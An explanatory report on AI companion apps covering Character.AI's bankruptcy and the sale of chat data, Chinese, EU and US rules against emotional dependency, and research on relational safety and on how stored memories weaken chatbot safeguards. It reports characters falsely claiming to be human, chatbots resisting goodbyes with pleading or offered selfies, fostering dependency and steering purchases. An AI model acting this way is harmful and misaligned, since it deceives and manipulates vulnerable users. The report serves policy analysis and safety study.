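Character.AI, a platform where people talk to AI characters, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It filed for Chapter 11 protection, which lets a US company keep operating while a court supervises the payment of its debts. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) reported that the company had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, warned that a buyer might acquire its vast collection of intimate conversations and license them further, and compared the case to that of 23andMe, a DNA testing company that went bankrupt after a data breach.

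The attorneys general of 42 states objected to the sale of Character.AI users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). The auction went ahead, and in early December a buyer won the platform with a bid of over $32 million, about 3 per cent of a billion-dollar valuation. The court must still approve the sale. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says the service will keep running and user data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

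An adult's private conversations would therefore go to the new owner along with the characters she confided in. Minors' records would not be transferred, but someone would still hold them until they were deleted. The promise can also protect only the minors the company knows about, so a 15-year-old who claimed to be 19 may count as an adult.

### How a confidence becomes an asset

When a user tells a character a secret, the company receives and stores it, though she may feel she told only the character. The characters do little to remind her of this. In November 2026, when the company was already in bankruptcy, Phillips asked two of them whether they were human, and both said yes. One was playing Oscar Wilde, so its answer fit the role, but a person talking to that character is unlikely to be thinking about the company's creditors.

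Those creditors have a claim on anything the company owns that can be sold. Section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code limits the sale of customers' personal information if the company's privacy policy prohibited such transfers, but a court can still approve the sale after an ombudsman is appointed to examine the privacy issues and a hearing is held. Customers have much less protection if the policy allowed transfers to a buyer from the start, and few users have read the policy's exact wording.

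The buyer has an innocent reason to want the chats, since a companion that had forgotten everything would disappoint its newly acquired users. But the buyer could also use the chats to train new models, or to sell things to lonely users through a character they already trust.

### What deletion and consent would change

Automatic deletion doesn't change the chance of a breach or bankruptcy, but it reduces the amount of conversation that can be stolen or sold. If a child talks to a toy every day for three years, a company that keeps everything ends up with 1,095 days of conversation. A company that deletes transcripts after 90 days, as Curio says it does, has only the most recent 90 days, which is 92 per cent less.

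Deleting conversations protects users less if the company keeps a summary of them. A profile that records a birth date, a brother's name and a fear of the dark takes up a few lines and may be more useful to a fraudster than the conversations it came from. Deletion would also have to cover the profile and any copies held by other companies.

When a platform asks users to consent to a transfer of their records, the number of records the buyer gets depends heavily on how the platform treats people who don't answer. If only 10 per cent of users reply and half of those agree, a rule that requires permission gives the buyer 5 per cent of the records. A rule that transfers records unless the user objects gives it 95 per cent, even though the users' answers are the same. People who stopped using the app years ago are the least likely to see the message, and they gain nothing from the transfer because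 they no longer have a companion to keep.

A current user has a harder choice, because refusing may mean losing the companion. Someone attached to it could agree to almost anything to keep it. Her consent would mean more if she could let the new owner use her chats to continue the relationship but refuse their use for advertising or training. The court could bind the buyer to those limits by making them a condition of the sale.

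Storing the memory on the user's own device would avoid much of this, since the company would have no central archive to expose or sell. In Common Sense Media's poll, 19 per cent of parents would accept an AI toy saving data only if the data stayed on the device, and 42 per cent wanted it to save nothing. But many toys and companions rely on language models that run on someone else's servers, so they would still have to send the user's words there for each reply. Families would have to trust the operator of those servers to delete the words afterwards.

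## Laws and tests against emotional dependency

New York and California are halting sales of AI toys, but adults in both states can still download companion apps and start romances with them. Most laws on companion apps regulate how the apps behave rather than ban them. China's rules go furthest, forbidding providers to induce emotional dependence in users of any age. The EU has proposed a similar rule for minors, while the American state laws already in force focus on disclosure and suicide prevention.

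These rules mainly address the bond between a user and an agent. Some also limit memory, but few deal with agents that speak first or have a body.

### China's ban on inducing dependence

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued measures on "human-like interaction services" on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' summary, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the measures cover services that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication to provide ongoing emotional interaction. They do not cover customer service, work assistants, or education and research tools.

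Article 8 forbids providers to cater to users so excessively that they induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships. It also forbids them to use emotional manipulation to induce unreasonable decisions that harm users' legitimate interests. Other articles turn these broad bans into more specific duties:

- Users must be able to leave by pressing a button, speaking or typing a keyword. The provider must then stop promptly and may not obstruct them by continuing the conversation.
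- Minors may not have virtual partners or virtual relatives at all. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other human-like services, and parents must be able to block characters and limit spending.
- Providers need a user's explicit consent to share conversations with third parties, unless the law provides otherwise. They must let users copy and delete their chats, and generally need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information.
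- Providers must tell users that they are talking to an AI, and display a reminder after every two hours of continuous use.

According to Latham & Watkins, the two-hour reminder is required for users who show signs of dependence, whereas Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* describes it as required for everyone. Even if it applies to everyone, it would miss most of the conduct in the earlier sections, because the conversations in the four-week trial and the farewell experiments were far shorter than two hours.

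Providers must assess the safety of a service before launch and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Provincial regulators review the reports every year, and app stores must check that a service has filed one. The largest fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is small for a big company, but regulators can also suspend the service. Just Security points out that the assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence. Regulators would have to infer it from figures such as how long people use the service.

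### What happened to the companions

China's largest AI companies complied by removing custom personas. Tencent's assistant Yuanbao dropped them on 30 June. Doubao and Qwen, which had about 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March, removed theirs around 15 July, ten days after announcing the change.

Some users who had spent years training a persona to talk like a dead relative or partner mourned its loss on the social platform Rednote. Others were angry at losing a companion they had come to see as a lover over two years of daily conversation. Some parents of small children were relieved. A rule against emotional dependence thus caused some of the separation distress that makes dependence a concern.

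It also moved some users to a product more devoted to companionship. ByteDance, which owns Doubao, directed them to Maoxiang, its app for chatting with personas. Beijing Daily found that Maoxiang's mode for minors left only four characters, all teachers or homework helpers. But under the app's privacy policy of 15 July, it "may" require age checks, and the user or a guardian had to turn the mode on. A child can also register with an adult's phone or identity number. Meanwhile, smaller companion apps kept operating.

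The measures don't precisely define sustained emotional interaction, so a company that runs a general assistant has good reason to delete anything that resembles a companion. A company whose only product is a companion would have to close to do that.

### The EU's threshold of significant harm

In May 2026, Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, found that the EU had no legal framework specific to AI companions. The nearest thing is Article 5 of the AI Act, which has banned harmful manipulation since February 2025. The ban applies only if four conditions hold together:

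1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort a person's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
3. She makes a decision that she would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to her, to someone else or to a group.

A hidden commission on the sleep course might meet the first condition, and a message timed for a bad night might meet the next two. A £9 subscription almost certainly doesn't meet the fourth. The words "aim or effect" help cover operators who never chose a tactic and only trained a model on whatever kept people talking. But such an operator could dispute whether it acted "purposefully".

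*Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), an analysis by the European consumer organisation BEUC that included tests of Replika and Character.AI, concludes that the Act's ban is of limited use against companion apps. It attributes this to uncertainty about which practices the ban covers and to a harm threshold that often excludes psychological harm. However, the Act's preamble mentions both psychological health and harm that accumulates over time, so the main difficulty may be proving that a particular app harmed someone who was already lonely when she installed it.

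### The KIDS Act

The European Commission proposed a more direct rule on 17 September 2026. Its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* aims to protect minors from risky digital services and AI systems under one set of rules. Parliament and the member states could still change it.

In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) analyses Article 14, which covers AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, they could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. They would have to assess risks before launch and, unless they are small firms, keep monitoring them afterwards. A chatbot inside a social network or game could not turn on automatically, and the service could not encourage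 minors to use it.

The word "likely" could refer to the risk to a particular child or to the chance that at least one child among all users becomes dependent. If a design makes one extra child in 20 dependent, dependency is unlikely for any particular child but practically certain to occur among a thousand users. A provider would prefer the first reading and a regulator the second. Roeingh adds that the same design may affect a ten-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Roeingh also points out that Article 14 doesn't expressly cover how companies train their models, although training can make a chatbot seem like a friend without anyone instructing it to.

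Children under 13 could not hold accounts on many social networks, but they could use AI companions if their parents allowed it through control tools. Galissaire (2026) questions this difference in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*. In a survey of 970 French people aged 11 to 17, 16 per cent of the 11- and 12-year-olds regularly used AI companions. Parents underestimated how much their children used AI, and only 32 per cent felt they had enough support to guide them. Members of the European Parliament had already called for a stricter rule, with a minimum age of 16 for AI companions unless parents agree (*New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*).

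European adults may have to wait for another law, the planned Digital Fairness Act. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, expects it to address many of the same design practices. Goutbeek (2026), of the European Policy Centre, considers existing EU law insufficient and makes three proposals for the new act.

### California, New York and the states that follow

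California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers AI systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs" that can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The law firm ZwillGen thinks this definition includes most general-purpose language models.

Operators must say that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a protocol to prevent it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If they know a user is a minor, they must also suggest a break every three hours and guard against sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. A user who has merely become dependent would struggle to win such a suit, because making someone dependent breaches none of these duties.

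An earlier draft of the law would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage heavy use. As Rogers (2026) recounts, child-safety groups came to see the final law as weakened and backed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which the governor did not sign.

New York's law has applied since November 2025. It defines a companion partly by its memory and by its asking unprompted emotional questions. The law is unusual in mentioning initiative, but it doesn't restrict either feature. Operators must detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services, and remind all users at least every three hours that they are talking to a computer. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations.

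Neither state requires companies to get approval before launching a companion, so enforcement starts only after something has gone wrong. Just Security notes that the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into seven companies had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action after nearly a year.

Laws in Oregon and Washington will go further from 1 January 2027. For minors, they target reward loops and messages in which a chatbot pretends that the user has abandoned it. Washington will also require operators to prevent a chatbot from contradicting the disclosure that it is an AI, according to BBB National Programs' *AI Chatbot Companions*. This requirement would cover the Character.AI characters that told Phillips they were human.

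### Which conduct the rules would reach

The table compares the four laws in force with the EU proposal.

| Conduct | China | EU AI Act | KIDS Act (proposed, minors only) | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not disclosing that it is an AI | Banned | Banned unless obvious | AI Act applies | Banned if users could be misled | Banned, with reminders every three hours |
| Resisting a goodbye | Banned | Only if significant harm is likely | Only if likely to create dependency | Not covered | Not covered |
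| Creating dependency | Banned for all ages | Only if significant harm is likely | Banned if the design makes it likely | Not covered | Not covered |
| Manipulative selling | Banned if it leads to unreasonable, harmful decisions | Only if significant harm is likely | No specific duty in the companion rules | Not covered | Not covered |
| Speaking first | No specific rule | No specific rule | Limited inside social networks and games | Not covered | Part of the definition, but allowed |
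| Reusing or sharing chats | Consent needed for sharing | Left to data protection law | No reuse by default, except for safety | Not covered | Not covered |

A chatbot's resistance to a user's goodbye is the easiest conduct to regulate, because an inspector can test for it from outside the company. In China, the reply "No, you're not going" would be a clear breach, and an offer to show the user a selfie probably would be too, since it obstructs her exit by continuing the conversation. Both replies would be lawful under California's and New York's companion chatbot laws. Washington's rule on abandonment would protect minors from a chatbot that pleads with them, but perhaps not from one that offers a selfie, which was the more effective tactic in De Freitas's experiment.

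The rules are weakest on selling. China's ban applies only if the customer makes an unreasonable decision, and it is hardly unreasonable to choose one seven-dollar book over another, even if the chatbot disparaged the alternatives because nobody had sponsored them. A US Senate bill, the *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), would address selling more directly, but only for children. It would ban advertising to them through chatbots, including product placement in conversations, according to a summary from Senator Curtis's office.

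Few rules would apply to the timing of the Thursday message or Meta's follow-ups. Public Citizen's *Model State Law*, a draft that the campaign group offers to legislators, covers "companionship nudging", which means prompting a minor to return for emotional support or companionship. ElliQ might send both companionship prompts and reminders to take heart tablets, and the definition covers only the first kind. It still would not apply to ElliQ, because ElliQ's owners are not minors.

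In a case like Character.AI's bankruptcy, the Chinese consent rule would also have prevented a buyer from receiving users' conversations along with the software unless those users consented. None of the American companion laws in the table would give users that control.

### Testing for harm that takes months

A ban on dependency needs a way to detect it. Roeingh imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells her that it missed her, and invites her back whenever she feels misunderstood. An inspector would find nothing wrong with any single message, but over several months the child might learn from them to rely on the companion instead of people.

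Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026), another model bill, would require independent testing before minors use a system. This testing should catch explicit content and goodbyes that pressure users to stay, but it can't run for years, and detecting slow effects requires data from long-term users. The annual independent audits in Senator Curtis's bill are better suited to detecting those effects.

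A provider could get good evidence by switching off a suspect feature, such as messages saying that the companion missed the user, for a random group and comparing both groups six months later. Suppose 5 per cent of people without the feature show signs of dependency, and the feature raises this to 6 per cent. With the formula used earlier for the shopping experiment, each group would need

n = 7.84 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.94) / 0.01² ≈ 8,150 people

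An app with 100,000 monthly users could run this test with about a sixth of them. The test would have to include questions about distress, enjoyment and social life, because longer use alone doesn't distinguish dependency from a good product. It would also have to include follow-up with users who quit. For children, the fairest design would remove the feature for some existing users rather than give it to new ones.

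A small app could not run such an experiment, and the KIDS Act would exempt small firms from monitoring after launch. They may not be able to afford that monitoring. But when China's large platforms shut their personas, its smaller apps carried on, so users may move to the firms that monitor least.

### Choosing replies by where the relationship is heading

A provider can use an experiment like this to learn whether a feature does harm on average, but not to decide what the software should write to a particular user at a given moment. *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (Picano and Niyato, 2026) proposes a method for making that decision, which evaluates a reply by where it might lead the relationship.

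The method divides relationships into five stages. A user starts by treating the agent as a tool (stage 0), then credits it with thoughts and feelings (stage 1), adapts her behaviour to its apparent social role (stage 2), becomes attached to it in daily life (stage 3), and finally lets it displace human relationships (stage 4). Only stage 4 counts as harmful, so attachment in stage 3 is acceptable under this method.

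At each turn, the software works through the following steps.

1. It looks for four cues in the user's message: whether she credits the agent with an inner life, treats it as a social partner, confides something vulnerable, or describes it taking the place of people.
2. It updates its estimate of her stage. Suppose it thought there was a 70 per cent chance that she was at stage 2 and a 30 per cent chance of stage 3, and then sees a cue that appears in 20 per cent of messages at stage 2 and 60 per cent at stage 3. The chance of stage 3 rises to 0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 56 per cent.
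3. It considers sequences of future replies, up to seven turns ahead. Each reply can reinforce companionship, agree with the user, stick to the task, challenge what she says or direct her towards other people.
4. It rejects any sequence with too high a chance of reaching stage 4 within eight turns. In the main tests the limit was 5 per cent. The sequence has to pass under three different models of how this user might react, in case one is wrong.
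5. It weighs the remaining sequences by their safety and usefulness, adds up the weights of all those that begin with the same kind of reply, and chooses the kind with the largest total.
6. A language model writes a reply of that kind, and the process starts again with the user's next message.

The fifth step favours replies that keep several safe options open. The weight of a sequence is

P(safe) × exp(total usefulness)

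where Picano and Niyato assign a usefulness of 1.00 to reinforcing companionship, 0.80 to agreeing, 0.60 to sticking to the task, 0.45 to challenging and 0.25 to redirecting. Suppose the software is planning two turns and every permitted sequence has a 97 per cent chance of staying safe. If a warm reply could safely be followed only by redirecting the user, its total is 0.97 × e^1.25, or 3.4. If a practical reply could be followed by anything except more warmth, its total is 0.97 × (e^1.40 + e^1.20 + e^1.05 + e^0.85), or 12.2. The software therefore gives the practical reply, although the warm one is more useful for now.

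Five kinds of reply over seven turns give 78,125 possible sequences, so the researchers trained a neural network to estimate the totals without listing them all. At seven turns, its choice matched that of the full calculation in 93 to 97 per cent of cases.

### Simulated users and missing false alarms

Picano and Niyato tested this system without human participants, on 600 simulated conversations of 30 turns each with users of low, medium and high susceptibility. They estimated how often each cue appears at each stage from 1,500 messages written by a language model. They also checked cue detection on 177 real messages to chatbots, but other language models supplied the correct answers for that check.

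The table shows results when the software planned two turns ahead with the 5 per cent limit.

| How the software chose replies | Conversations reaching stage 4 | Replies directing the user to other people |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most useful | 99.8% | 0% |
| Mostly warm or agreeable, like current products | 67.7% | 10.3% |
| Intervening when a crisis seemed likely | 4.3% | 44.0% |
| Filter using only the latest message | 2.7% | 27.7% |
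| Filter with memory | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| The new planner | 2.7% | 18.4% |

The planner did no better than a filter that looked only at the latest message, though it redirected people less often. It did better when the researchers made redirection less effective at reversing attachment, which makes sense because looking ahead matters more when mistakes are hard to undo. When it planned seven turns ahead under those conditions, 0.2 per cent of conversations reached stage 4, compared with 9 per cent for the filter with memory, and the two were almost equally useful.

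No one knows how hard they are to undo with real people. The simulation gives a user a 6 per cent chance of moving up a stage after a neutral reply. The researchers chose that figure themselves because the literature had none. A companionable reply multiplies the chance by 7.4, to about 44 per cent. At that rate, a typical user would go from asking for a recipe to replacing her friends in about nine messages. The warm chatbots had no detectable effect on social health in the four-week trial, so the simulation probably exaggerates the danger by a wide margin.

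Picano and Niyato don't report how often the planner steered people who were in no danger. The closest figure they give is that its best estimate of the user's stage was wrong in 44 per cent of turns. The planner also redirected the user in nearly one reply in five. A user who has just said she has nobody to talk to might not like being told to talk to someone, but Picano and Niyato assume in their simulation that such replies protect her.

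The planner also looks only eight turns ahead, whereas dependency may take months to develop. The idea of judging a whole path is sound, and a provider could estimate better numbers from long-term data. Until somebody does, a regulator would learn very little about a real product from its passing this test.

### Memory can make a model less careful

A system needs some memory of a relationship to track it over time. The KIDS Act would restrict chatbot memory because memory lets a chatbot accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns, but the Act makes an exception for safety. Roeingh gives the example of a child who discloses suicidal thoughts one evening. If the chatbot has no record of this the next morning, it may misinterpret her next message.

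In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (January 2026), Guo, Guo and colleagues found that memory can also weaken a model's safeguards. They gave chatbots harmless memories of ten fictional users, including their hobbies, work and plans, then sent harmful requests and compared the answers with those of the same models without memories. They tested five memory systems on each of five models, with three memories retrieved per request.

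| Model | Harmful answers without memory | With memory, across five systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5 to 29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8 to 29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9 to 24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0 to 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4 to 30.9% |

The paper's headline increase of 15.8 to 243.7 per cent is relative to the models without memory. The absolute rise was 4 to 22 percentage points. DeepSeek's answers to requests about self-harm changed the most, from 1 per cent harmful without memory to between 20 and 40 per cent with it.

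Guo and colleagues call the cause "intent legitimation". In their example, a model that has a user's hiking trips in its memory treats a dangerous request as an innocent question about campfires. Memories had the strongest effect when they matched the subject of the request, so a history of money worries made a model more likely to help with financial crime. In one model, adding memories also moved the internal representation of harmful requests closer to that of harmless ones.

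Rewording requests to suit each user's life had the largest effect for Deborah, a fictional woman who had lost people close to her and relied on the assistant emotionally. She resembles the users that companion apps attract. But the researchers tested one request at a time, on models that are no longer the newest, so the study doesn't show how a companion would respond over a long conversation.

Before answering, the agent identified memories that might excuse the request and received a short reminder not to use them that way. On GPT-4o-mini, this cut harmful answers by about 27 per cent on average, and two of the three systems tested became safer than the model without memory. Those two scored about as well as before on a memory test, while the third's score fell by nearly a fifth.

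This weakens the argument that a companion needs full memory to keep a user safe. A chatbot could store a warning that a user had mentioned suicide without keeping a record of her hiking trips. The KIDS Act's safety exception would be easier to defend if it covered only narrow records like this warning.

### A monitor that knows who is lonely

Picano and Niyato's planner needs a profile of how susceptible each user is and how readily they recover. An operator that wanted users to become more attached could use the same profile to steer them toward stage 3 instead of away from stage 4. The data would also help fraudsters find promising targets, such as people who have replaced their friends with an app.

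But the planner doesn't need an archive of conversations. Between messages, it could keep only each user's profile and 15 numbers, the probabilities of five stages under each of three user models. Storing this data on the user's own phone, deleting it after a few months and barring the sales system from reading it would reduce the risk considerably. For research on long-term harm, a provider could ask volunteers for more detail and leave everyone else's conversations alone.

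China's measures require much more intrusive monitoring. Users must register their age and a guardian or emergency contact. If a provider detects a threat to someone's life or a major loss of property, it must intervene and promptly notify the registered contact. This could save a life, but a false alarm reveals a private conversation to a relative, possibly the one the user was complaining about. The same article that bans emotional manipulation also bans content that subverts state power or promotes "historical nihilism", so companies have to screen intimate conversations for political content too.

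The evidence for automatically monitoring users for emotional dependency is too weak to justify the intrusion. Testing how an app replies when users say goodbye, or running a randomized experiment with volunteers, intrudes on far fewer people and gives regulators more reliable results.

### Adults who want a companion

Just Security argues that American law should follow China in treating dependency as a risk at every age, since lonely pensioners use AI companions too. The Centre for Future Generations' *Cognitive integrity is the next frontier in AI governance* makes a similar point about European rules for children. The weaknesses that the apps exploit last into adulthood, so users "age out of protection" while they are still vulnerable.

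Others give more weight to choice. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), written for Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), includes "user choice and autonomy" among its principles for legislation, along with privacy-respecting defaults that users can change. Adults are free to devote themselves to a religion, a football club or a bad relationship, and the state does not normally ask whether they have become dependent.

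The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished soft from hard paternalism. Soft paternalism protects people from choices that are not really theirs, for example because someone has deceived or pressured them. Hard paternalism overrides choices they have made freely and with enough information. A rule that makes an app stop when the user says goodbye is barely paternalistic, since it helps her do what she has already decided to do. Requiring disclosure of commissions is also easy to defend. Banning virtual partners for adults would be hard paternalism. China's measures do not go that far, although the largest platforms' response had much the same effect on their users.

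A ban on inducing dependency falls between these. It is reasonable when an operator gets users to return by making them feel guilty or rewarding them unpredictably, because people seldom choose an app for those features. It is much less reasonable when a user has deliberately chosen a possessive character, provided the character obeys any limits she sets in advance. If she decides on Sunday that she wants no messages after ten at night, the app should still obey on Thursday, whatever its person model predicts about her mood.

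Adults who already have a companion also deserve reasonable notice before losing it. China requires providers to warn users before closing a service and to let them copy their chats, but ten days is very little time to part with a voice modelled on a dead husband, and saved chats don't replace talking to it. Letting existing users continue for longer, while the company accepted no new ones, would have reduced the distress without weakening the rule for anyone else.

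An adult may be content to prefer her AI companion to other people. Picano and Niyato's planner would steer her towards friends by changing the companion's replies, and their method doesn't require the app to tell her. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum treat manipulation as hidden influence, so on their account steering her without telling her would be manipulation, even if it were for her own good. An operator could avoid this by explaining what the safeguard does and letting her turn it off.
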